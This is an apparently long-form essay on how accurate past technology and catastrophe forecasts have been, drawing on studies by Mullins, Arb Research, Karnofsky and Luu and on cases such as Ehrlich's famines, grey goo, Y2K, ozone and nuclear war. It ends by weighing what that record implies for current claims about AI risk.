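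Carie Mullins, who worked on the 2013 study, later applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish the outcomes of 435. About 35 per cent of those succeeded. The rate was 37 per cent for technology and lowest for the economy, at 18 per cent. *The Year 2000* was one of the documents, and 12 of its 32 forecasts (38 per cent) succeeded, which is fairly close to Albright's result.

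Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate this time. Accuracy was 34 per cent for forecasts exactly ten years ahead and 36 per cent for those more than twenty years ahead. This may be partly because the margin for counting a forecast as correct widens with its range, from three years either side for a forecast ten years ahead to about ten years either side for one 33 years ahead.

Mullins's results by forecasting method look more useful:

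| Method | Succeeded | Forecasts checked | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 48% | 80 | 3 |
| Extending trends without numbers | 41% | 37 | 1 |
| Models | 38% | 109 | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 30% | 133 | 4 |
| Asking experts | 16% | 61 | 1 |

(Another 15 forecasts used other methods.)

The last row mostly reflects a single, odd document, a 1964 RAND survey of experts. The survey included a prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. The three documents that extended numerical trends also differed widely, with success rates of 68, 43 and 20 per cent, so the choice of document mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Mullins tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its features but couldn't. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work for Open Philanthropy, found the results "difficult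 to learn from".

### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test this, he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, so he could not be accused of picking people known for accurate predictions.

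Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, used only their non-fiction, about a third of which the team managed to collect. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. He calculated each success rate without the ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column puts them back in and gives no credit for them:

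| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was quite impressive because many of the correct predictions weren't obvious when Asimov made them. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke's record seemed solid to Karnofsky and Heinlein's bad. Of the 17 difficult predictions by Heinlein that Arb could settle, only one was right. Karnofsky concluded that the three were collectively mediocre but not clueless.

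### Luu's harsher marks

Luu assessed people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Luu rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 per cent. Others on the list were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due.

Part of the difference comes from which forecasters and predictions each side examined. Luu's futurists became known for predicting enormous changes, often within 10 or 20 years. Luu's samples also varied in quality. Luu judged Kurzweil by a Wikipedia list that left out his successful chess prediction, and Kaku by roughly the first half of one book.

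Accuracy rates also depend on how leniently predictions are graded. Luu argues that Karnofsky should have counted near misses as misses instead of dropping them. That is right, but Arb put near misses and truly ambiguous predictions in the same category, so the fair rate lies between the last two columns of the table. Luu also thinks Karnofsky was too generous in calling Kurzweil's record "mediocre" to "fine". When volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, only three had an average mark that rounded to "true".

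The hardest disagreements are about how to score vague predictions. Most of the three writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also marked a statement that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest" as "unambiguously right". Luu wouldn't have scored it at all, because a statement that something may happen can't turn out false. Luu is surely right here, since counting such statements would make any forecaster look accurate.

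One of Clarke's predictions shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on who grades it. In 1964 Clarke wrote that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, and that "perhaps only fifty years from now" people would be able to conduct their business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked this as correct, and Karnofsky agreed, assuming Clarke meant something like a business call.

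Luu didn't grade this prediction of Clarke's, but generally grades predictions as written. By 2014 mobile phones had made the first part true for most people, though mostly through masts and cables rather than satellites. The second part was too strong, because plenty of business still depended on meeting in person. Luu would count this near miss as a miss, or perhaps not as a prediction at all, because Clarke included the word "perhaps". A more lenient grade seems fairer, since anyone who had taken Clarke's advice in 1964 would have been well prepared for 2014.

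Strict markers can also overlook correct predictions. Leech recalls often smirking at a claim before realising it had come true under a different name. Lenient markers can be influenced by what they already know. For example, Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, reads Heinlein's 1950 line that interplanetary travel is "yours when you pay for it" as a claim that no technical obstacles remained. Arb's marker took it to mean commercial trips to other planets and marked it wrong.

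A very small test provides some evidence that Arb's marks weren't arbitrary. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a language model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and a marking scheme similar to Arb's. The model gave the same mark as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and generally gave the others lower marks.

Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein still do significantly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list when near misses count against them, so the grading doesn't explain the whole gap. Luu's grades are more useful for deciding whether to rely on a futurist's exact words, while Karnofsky's are more useful for judging whether a writer was roughly right about the future.

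### What accurate forecasts have in common

The best-supported finding is that forecasts about computing and information are more accurate than forecasts about physical things. Albright found this in forecasts from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found it in forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots but couldn't explain it from their data. Forecasts over shorter horizons are also more accurate, at least up to about ten years.

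The three writers' scores also suggest that it is easier to predict what a technology will be able to do than what people will do with it. Excluding ambiguous cases, 110 of the three writers' combined 216 predictions about technical capability were right (51 per cent), compared with 61 of 173 about effects on the economy or culture (35 per cent). According to Scientific American, Asimov expected people in 2014 to suffer from "the disease of boredom" because machines had taken most of their work.

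Numbers and trends help forecasters, but less reliably than Mullins's table suggests. In one very good example from AI, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human in 1997.

But Luu's futurists extended trends too. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), often chose trends that were about to stop, such as the rising speed of travel. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, then concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Around 2000, many futurists assumed that computers would keep getting faster at the old rate, although undergraduate courses were already teaching why that was in doubt. A trend is a much better guide for someone who knows what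 is driving it and what could stop it.

Luu therefore puts most weight on technical depth. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got about half of them right. Microsoft employees foresaw in internal memos in the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. But Luu chose these examples from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. Expertise also failed in some cases. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market, and Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for the book that scored 3 per cent.

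A perfect record doesn't necessarily show much foresight. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by waiting for someone to make a rash claim and betting against it. This is a good way to test other people's claims, but like Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts, it will rarely give early notice of a big change.

### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were about as likely to name a date that was too early as one that was too late, and so did Mullins. But researchers can only measure an error in years for events that have happened, so the comparison excludes forecasts such as Kahn and Wiener's prediction of human hibernation. These are the most over-optimistic forecasts, and leaving them out makes forecasters look more balanced than they were.

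None of these studies systematically counts technologies that arrived but that no one on the list had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the studies' most serious limitation. A military planner could suffer more from failing to foresee one weapon than from predicting ten that never appear.

Whether forecasters expect too much or too little seems to depend on the field. The economist John Kay, looking back at Kahn and Wiener's work, argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much from materials, transport and medicine, and too little only from electronics. Andrew Odlyzko similarly argues in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but that computers and wireless telephones surprised even some of the people who made them.

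### From ordinary technologies to transformative ones

Forecasts of human-level AI have fallen far short of the 80 per cent record that Albright found for computing, even though human-level AI runs on computers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to one likely reason, the lack of an accepted rating for general intelligence like the one for chess programs. Forecasters can extrapolate the price of computing or the score on a test, but they then have to guess which price or score would amount to human-level AI. Moravec got the extrapolation right and still couldn't say when intelligent robots would arrive.

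Karnofsky thinks the studies are encouraging enough anyway. He argues that Asimov and the others were guessing with little effort, whereas recent forecasts of transformative AI draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and training in using probabilities. Even if those forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, he would take them seriously because so much is at stake.

Luu replies that effort and probabilities don't help if the crucial number is a guess. One of the main reports Karnofsky relies on gives about an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100. Its model gives between 34 and 88 per cent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and Luu says the person who estimated this wasn't an expert on computer chips. That is a good reason to distrust the 80 per cent figure, but not a reason to expect transformative AI later than the report does.

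Karnofsky's argument requires only that forecasts have a modest chance of being right, and a success rate of 30 or 45 per cent would be enough. But that rate is an average over very different predictions. Satellite television and human hibernation were on the same list, and nobody should have given them the same chance in 1967. Arb's scores offer some support for taking bold predictions seriously. Of the 62 difficult predictions it could settle, 25 were right, or 40 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for all predictions. But Arb's markers called a prediction difficult if it departed from what people expected at the time, and an unexpected development may not change the world very much. Reading documents on a phone was an unexpected idea in 1964, but it is a much smaller change than a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work.

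## Predicted catastrophes from other technologies

Most of the forecasts that Albright, Mullins and Arb Research scored were about useful inventions. Today's warnings about AI more closely resemble earlier warnings that a technology, or industry in general, would soon kill huge numbers of people. Nobody seems to have scored those warnings in large batches, so the evidence is a set of famous cases. People acted on some of these warnings, which makes it hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or the response worked.

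### Famine and overpopulation

The most recent doomsday to come due was Friday 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, traces it to a paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues. They had noticed that the world's population grew faster the larger it became, and they fitted a curve to the historical figures. Slightly simplified, it is:

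population = 179 billion ÷ years left until November 2026

The paper's formula gives about 2.7 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3 billion. It gives 179 billion for November 2025 and infinity a year later. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, because growth began to slow within a decade of the paper. The formula matched past growth well, but it included no reason for the trend to continue. The exact day was presumably a joke, since the fit left several years of uncertainty and the day was also von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster correctly assumed that people would keep finding ways to feed themselves.

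Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, forecast vast famines "sometime between 1970 and 1985" in a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) narrowed this to the 1970s and said that hundreds of millions of people would starve. It sold about three million copies.

Others agreed with him. In *Famine: 1975!*, an agronomist and a retired American diplomat saw no prospect of raising food production or cutting birth rates in time, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*. World Bank officials disagreed, arguing that people had the power to prevent mass starvation and that doomsday predictions could fulfil themselves by persuading donors that help was pointless.

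Starvation killed four to five million people in the 1970s, mostly because of wars, according to a count by the economist Stephen Devereux in Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. If Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, his prediction was too high by a factor of at least 40. The share of people who go hungry has since fallen from about one in four to one in ten, while the population has more than doubled. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) finds that death rates from famine fell to very low levels in the second half of the twentieth century, and that conflict and abuses of power now cause most of the remaining deadly famines.

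Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong even if better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation averted the disaster, because he had written that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He had also recommended a different remedy, a smaller population.

Ehrlich later said that the famines were "scenarios" and complained that people kept quoting them as predictions. The book does contain that caveat. But in 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", and even Stanford University's notice of his death, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), describes the book as having "predicted dire consequences". In November 2026 a tribute in a leading scientific journal put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026) objected to this in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, and she has a point, because Ehrlich gave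 a death toll and a decade, which are specific enough to check.

The alarm about overpopulation contributed to a wave of population programmes, and in 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. Ehrlich denied responsibility for the abuses, but he had wanted the United States to press other governments into vasectomy campaigns. The argument that it is worth tolerating 99 false alarms for each real threat works only if false alarms do little harm, and this one contributed to serious harm.

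### Grey goo

In Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology and described a danger that came with it. Suppose a microscopic machine can build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36 such periods, so one machine becomes

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

and in less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw material long before. Drexler gave no date. "Grey goo" became the popular name for the result, and Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* took the fear to a larger audience.

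The idea had weak support among chemists. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that machines couldn't place atoms one by one as Drexler proposed, because the atoms would stick to the tool. Drexler never accepted this, but he gave up on grey goo for another reason. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he calls it "an obsolete distraction". He and a colleague had concluded that a desktop factory with tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of self-copying machines, so nobody would have a reason to build the swarm, which would be difficult. He still thought runaway copying was physically possible, but that deliberate misuse, such as new weapons, was the greater danger.

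Drexler had a motive for saying this, because he believed the scare had made his subject taboo in the United States for a decade. His engineering argument still seems sensible, though nobody has built the desktop factory either. His warning gave no date, so the passage of time hasn't refuted it. Yudkowsky's version predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, which didn't happen.

Drexler said he outlined the worst case because he feared that excitement about benefits such as curing cancer would lead people to ignore the risks. In hindsight, he would still have raised the scenario, but with a less catchy name.

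### The year-2000 bug

Programmers in the early decades of computing often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might mistake 1 January 2000 for 1 January 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager brought the problem to wide attention with a 1993 *Computerworld* article, "Doomsday 2000". Engineers broadly agreed that the fault was real but disagreed about how far the failures would spread. Some popular accounts predicted blackouts and empty shops, and the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent.

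Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs. Very little then went wrong. The American government lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, which produced wrong estimates of the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, so Yardeni's forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.49.

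People who did the repairs often resent the suggestion that the Y2K bug was a hoax, and they are right to. Anyone could test a system by setting its clock to 11:59 p.m. on 31 December 1999, and many systems failed the test. The failure in Sheffield came from a faulty system that someone had missed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from countries that did much less. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain. The US State Department was worried enough to let non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia and three neighbouring countries over the new year. Those places didn't collapse, which suggests that expensive repairs were not all that prevented a collapse elsewhere.

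Countries that spent little on repairs may have had few problems for several reasons. Most business software came from Western suppliers, whose repairs reached customers everywhere. Some countries had few computers in essential services, or had installed them recently enough to avoid the worst programming shortcuts. A country might also have spent little because it had little to repair, so its lack of problems is weak evidence of what would have happened elsewhere without repairs. These explanations fit Russia fairly well, but they fit Italy less well because it was a rich country with many old computers.

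The repairs probably prevented many ordinary failures, some of them serious, but a cheaper effort would probably also have prevented the predicted collapse, if a collapse was ever likely. Engineers can often fix a broken billing program within days, so waiting to fix systems until they failed would have been reasonable in many cases, though not for a power station.

### The ozone layer

The case that a catastrophe was averted is much stronger for the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight would split off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom would destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reaction does not use up the chlorine.

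Manufacturers disputed this, but the US National Academy of Sciences backed the main argument within two years. Scientists were less sure about the size of the effect, and over the next decade the Academy's estimates of the eventual loss ranged from a few per cent to about 16 per cent. In 1985, British researchers reported that springtime ozone over one of their Antarctic stations had already fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. The forecasters had identified the right cause but underestimated the loss where it was worst, because their models left out ice clouds, on whose surfaces chlorine destroys ozone far faster.

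In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs, and they later tightened the limits until production almost ended. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, though a hole still opens over Antarctica each year.

The effect of the ozone treaty can't be tested by comparing countries, as it could for the year-2000 bug, because all countries share one atmosphere. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs, and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Better evidence than this model came by accident after 2012, when the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas, began to fall more slowly than expected. Researchers traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, the authorities acted against illegal producers, and the faster decline resumed. So the amount of CFCs in the air depends on what factories do, and the chemistry linking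 these gases to ozone loss is well established, which makes it very likely that the treaty mattered.

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), a long attack on technological doomsaying, mentions the replacement of CFCs only in passing, among problems that industry "was perfectly able to solve". Industry was able to replace them, but mostly did so after governments required it in response to the warning about ozone depletion.

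### Nuclear war

In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* that the human race might well be extinct by the end of the century, and put the odds at "about three to one against survival". *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) quotes this as an example of bad foresight. Russell gave a number and a date, so his forecast can be scored. His odds imply a 75 per cent chance of extinction, and humanity survived, so the Brier penalty is 0.75², or about 0.56. Russell was a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons and may have meant his odds partly as a warning.

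In 1979, Hans Morgenthau, one of the most respected scholars of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war", that the war would be nuclear, and that nothing could prevent it (quoted in Mueller, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*). He gave no year, saying only that the international system couldn't survive "for long". After 47 years without such a war, it is fair to call his prediction wrong.

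However, several near misses make their confidence look less foolish than the outcome suggests. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 9 November 1979, the same year as Morgenthau's forecast, NORAD's computers showed a huge Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Fighters took off before staff confirmed the mistake. In September 1983, a few months after *WarGames* opened, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight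 on clouds as launches.

These stories are also some evidence of safety, since someone caught the error each time and a false alarm is still several steps from a war. But in at least two of the three cases, a lot depended on one person's judgement under pressure, which no one had designed as a safeguard.

Survival tells us less than it seems to. If the yearly risk stays the same, then

chance of getting through *n* years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

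Russell's odds for the 37 years to 2000 imply a yearly risk of about 3.7 per cent. The chance of surviving those years was 69 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 96 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Survival to 2000 was nearly four times as likely at 0.1 per cent as at Russell's rate, which is evidence against his estimate. But it was only about 1.4 times as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it barely helps to distinguish between those two rates. The record also could not have confirmed a forecast of a war that killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to check it. At Russell's rate, the chance of surviving to the end of 2026 would be less than one in ten, so he was probably too pessimistic. Survival is still easily consistent with a risk of 1 per cent a year, which most people would find appalling.

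Landau-Taylor describes how people's fears shifted from the nuclear explosions themselves to worldwide fallout, and then in the 1980s to "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests. He thinks the nuclear winter prediction has held up badly. Smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as high as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared sooner than models had predicted. Both are reasons to expect a milder winter than in the early models, but they don't rule one out, and nobody can settle the question without a nuclear war. Landau-Taylor accepts that the bombs alone could kill a hundred million people, which would be a catastrophe even if civilisation survived.

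### Dangers that experts dismissed, and forecasts that held up

Nuclear weapons are also the best-known case of an expert failing to foresee a danger. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason to think so, because experimenters split nuclei by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

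Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in *The Times*, and it irritated him. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element's atoms split when they absorbed a neutron and each released two more, the first split would cause two more, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, all within a tiny fraction of a second.

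Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and his first guesses were wrong. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that very powerful bombs might be possible. In August 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb.

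Like Hubert Dreyfus on AI, Rutherford was right about the methods of his day but wrong to dismiss methods that nobody had thought of yet. His mistake shows that an eminent expert's confident dismissal can be very weak evidence when it depends on nobody having a new idea. It doesn't show that lone dissenters are usually right, since many other people must have had alarming ideas that came to nothing.

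The record on global warming is better because it doesn't depend on one anecdote. In 1972 John Sawyer of the British Meteorological Office predicted that carbon dioxide would warm the world by 0.6°C by 2000, and the actual rise was about half a degree. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues later checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the team adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection was too warm largely because he overestimated future levels of methane and CFCs. Part of that error arose because the Montreal Protocol succeeded in cutting CFC emissions.

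These were projections of temperature, a physical quantity with known causes, not forecasts of catastrophe. The popular versions did much worse. Landau-Taylor points to predictions that coastal cities would be under water by 2015. Someone who remembers only those predictions will think climate science failed. Remembering only the temperature projections may instead lead people to trust the more dramatic claims too much.

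### Whether alarm is a habit

Some critics think warnings about AI come from a habit of expecting doom, whatever the evidence. Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, wrote in response to the 2023 pause letter that people are "terrible at foresight—especially apocalyptic foresight". Besides Russell and Ehrlich, he cited the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who in 1970 expected three quarters of all animal species to be extinct by 2000, and a geologist who in 2002 thought declining oil production might lead to human extinction. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents AI as one more in a long line of scares, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

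The warning about ozone was right, so not all warnings of technological catastrophe have been wrong. Bailey doesn't claim that they all were, but his list, like the online archive of failed AI predictions, is flawed because it leaves out every warning that came true.

John Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that Americans exaggerate threats, starts his list after the First World War. He quotes a British prime minister's prediction that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, and links it to chemical weapons, which armies then hardly used. The speaker was Stanley Baldwin, who was not prime minister when he said it in 1932, and the fuller quotation in Palladium shows that he was talking about aircraft. He was wrong about civilisation, since Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about seven per cent of Europeans, much the same share as the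 Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. But the war did come, and bombers burned whole cities, so counting the prediction as simply wrong would leave out a lot.

Mueller also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and gives the peaceful end of the Cold War as an example. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because if people restrained a real danger, the warnings may have helped, and the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the alarm was foolish. He also complains that people who give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to say afterwards that they were "90 percent right". He is right that such a claim is hard to test, but it would be odd to prefer Morgenthau's certainty just because it was easier to refute.

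Landau-Taylor has the most developed version of the argument. He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse before 1914, even during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks the First World War created a lasting demand for such stories. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, without anyone admitting that the predicted apocalypse is not coming.

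Ehrlich's career and grey goo both fit this pattern well, but true warnings can spread in the same way. Scientists described the threat to the ozone layer, some stressed the worst cases, and newspapers simplified the science. So the pattern explains why people may believe a claim without good evidence, but not whether the claim is false. Landau-Taylor largely accepts this. He writes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that the world is surely closer to being able to destroy itself than it was in 1918. He objects mainly to claims about timing, where writers go from "possible in principle" to "happening soon" without solid evidence.

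The LessWrong essay *The Doomers Were Right* argues that many people who warned of social harm from new inventions and customs correctly predicted what would happen, and that later generations just stopped minding. People memorise and recite less than they did before books were common, they sing together less, and children roam less on their own. This is a good objection to the claim that alarm is always wrong, because the people who judge an old warning have usually grown up with the change and hold the values that came with it.

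Readers pointed out that the essay's examples are selected too. Some parents feared that Dungeons & Dragons would turn a generation to satanism, which did not happen. The change people blamed was sometimes a symptom of a trend already under way. A gradual loss of customs is also so unlike the death of everyone that being right about one is weak evidence about the other.

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the agricultural and industrial revolutions made life better in the long run but also did immense harm that lasted for generations. A forecaster in 1800 would have been wrong to predict the end of the world but right to predict decades of misery for many factory workers.

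The cases sort roughly as follows, although several fit their category only in part:

| Verdict | Prediction | Made | Backing among experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Infinite population in November 2026 | 1960 | One paper in *Science* | About 8.3 billion people |
| Failed | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | 1967–68 | Considerable, but disputed | Four to five million deaths, mostly from war |
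| Failed | Runaway nanomachines | 1986, no deadline | Weak | Nobody built them, and Drexler called the idea obsolete |
| Averted | CFCs destroy much of the ozone layer | 1974 | Strong by 1976 | Serious damage, then a treaty and slow recovery |
| Averted in part | Computers fail in 2000 | 1993 | Strong for the fault, weak for a collapse | Few failures, even where repairs were modest |
| Unresolved | Nuclear war | 1963 and 1979 | Divided | No war and several near misses, though Russell's date has passed |
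| Borne out | A nuclear chain reaction | 1933 | Very weak | Reactor in 1942, bombs in 1945 |
| Borne out | Warming from carbon dioxide | 1970s onwards | Grew stronger over time | Most projections close to the observed rise |
| Borne out in part | Social harms from new inventions and customs | Various | Mostly not a matter for experts | Some arrived, and people stopped minding |

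## What past failures can and cannot show about present claims

Critics such as Bailey and Mueller cite failed doomsday predictions against AI researchers' current claims. Two claims from the autumn of 2026 are specific enough to test this argument on.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, made one such claim in September, when he publicly backed Jacob Coxon, the colleague who had resigned. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low". He was worried about models that might soon improve themselves. Axios lists similar numbers from Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 per cent) and Elon Musk (up to 20).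 Dario Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

The AI Futures Project makes the other claim, that AI will match or surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. People can check this fairly soon. Hubinger's claim is much harder to test, since even ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against it.

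### The argument step by step

"Past predictions failed, so this one will" leaves out several steps:

1. People have often predicted that AI would soon transform or destroy human life, and they were wrong.
2. The claims of 2026 are of the same kind.
3. Each past failure is a separate piece of evidence.
4. A failure counts against the predicted event as well as its date.

Everyone who predicted that human-level AI would exist by a year that has now passed was wrong. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have hardly any track record, since the writer who searched for failed ones found none with a date. Someone who cites past failures against Hubinger is therefore mostly citing failed predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, not about catastrophe.

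Scott Alexander argued in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten that the failure of old predictions doesn't show that new ones will fail. He was responding to a thread that said people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and AI would too. He compares this to reasoning that since somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. The coffee example is also inaccurate, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and the coffee houses did help to do so. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same kind of argument when it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" to show that superintelligence may be possible. A single case can refute only the few people who claim to be certain.

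A long list of needless panics might be better evidence, but Alexander points out that there is also a long list of dangers people ignored, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He doubts that anybody has established whether people more often panic needlessly or ignore real dangers, which we would need to know to decide which list to trust. An example is also almost worthless as evidence if the person offering it went looking for it.

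A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested a better version of the argument, which is that people are really relying on a rule that threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them stands to gain. The rule is sensible, and Axios notes that some people took Hubinger's post for marketing because it appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But the rule fits Coxon badly, since he had just left the company.

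How likely the 2027 claim looks also depends heavily on which past forecasts it is compared with. Judged by the record of past arrival dates, it has almost no chance. It looks quite promising when judged by Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing, about 80 per cent of which came true, and forecasts of AI test scores since 2022 have mostly been too cautious. Supporters of the claim can correctly point out that Good and Simon had no measurements of AI doing AI research, but the enthusiasts of the 1980s also had new evidence, since expert systems were saving companies money. The claim therefore depends on whether the new evidence is good, which past failures can't settle.

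### Shared sources and missed dates

The failures were not independent. Many of the collected arrival dates came from one circle of futurists, and several people made more than one prediction from the same hardware trend. If thirty people rely on the same wrong estimate of the brain's computing power, their failed predictions are evidence of only one mistake.

*AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) traces present debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vernor Vinge's, and calls it "a scandal" that this science-fiction dream is still shaping the discussion. If this history is right, the old failures are more relevant to the new claims, because both come from related ideas. But an idea's origin doesn't make it false, and it doesn't affect what models can do in 2026, such as how well they write code.

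Whether a missed date counts against the event itself is easiest to see with a desk. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a lost letter is in one of eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance that it isn't in the desk at all. Each drawer starts with a 10 per cent chance. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67 per cent,

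and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. The search has made it less likely that the letter is in the desk but *more* likely that it is in the next drawer.

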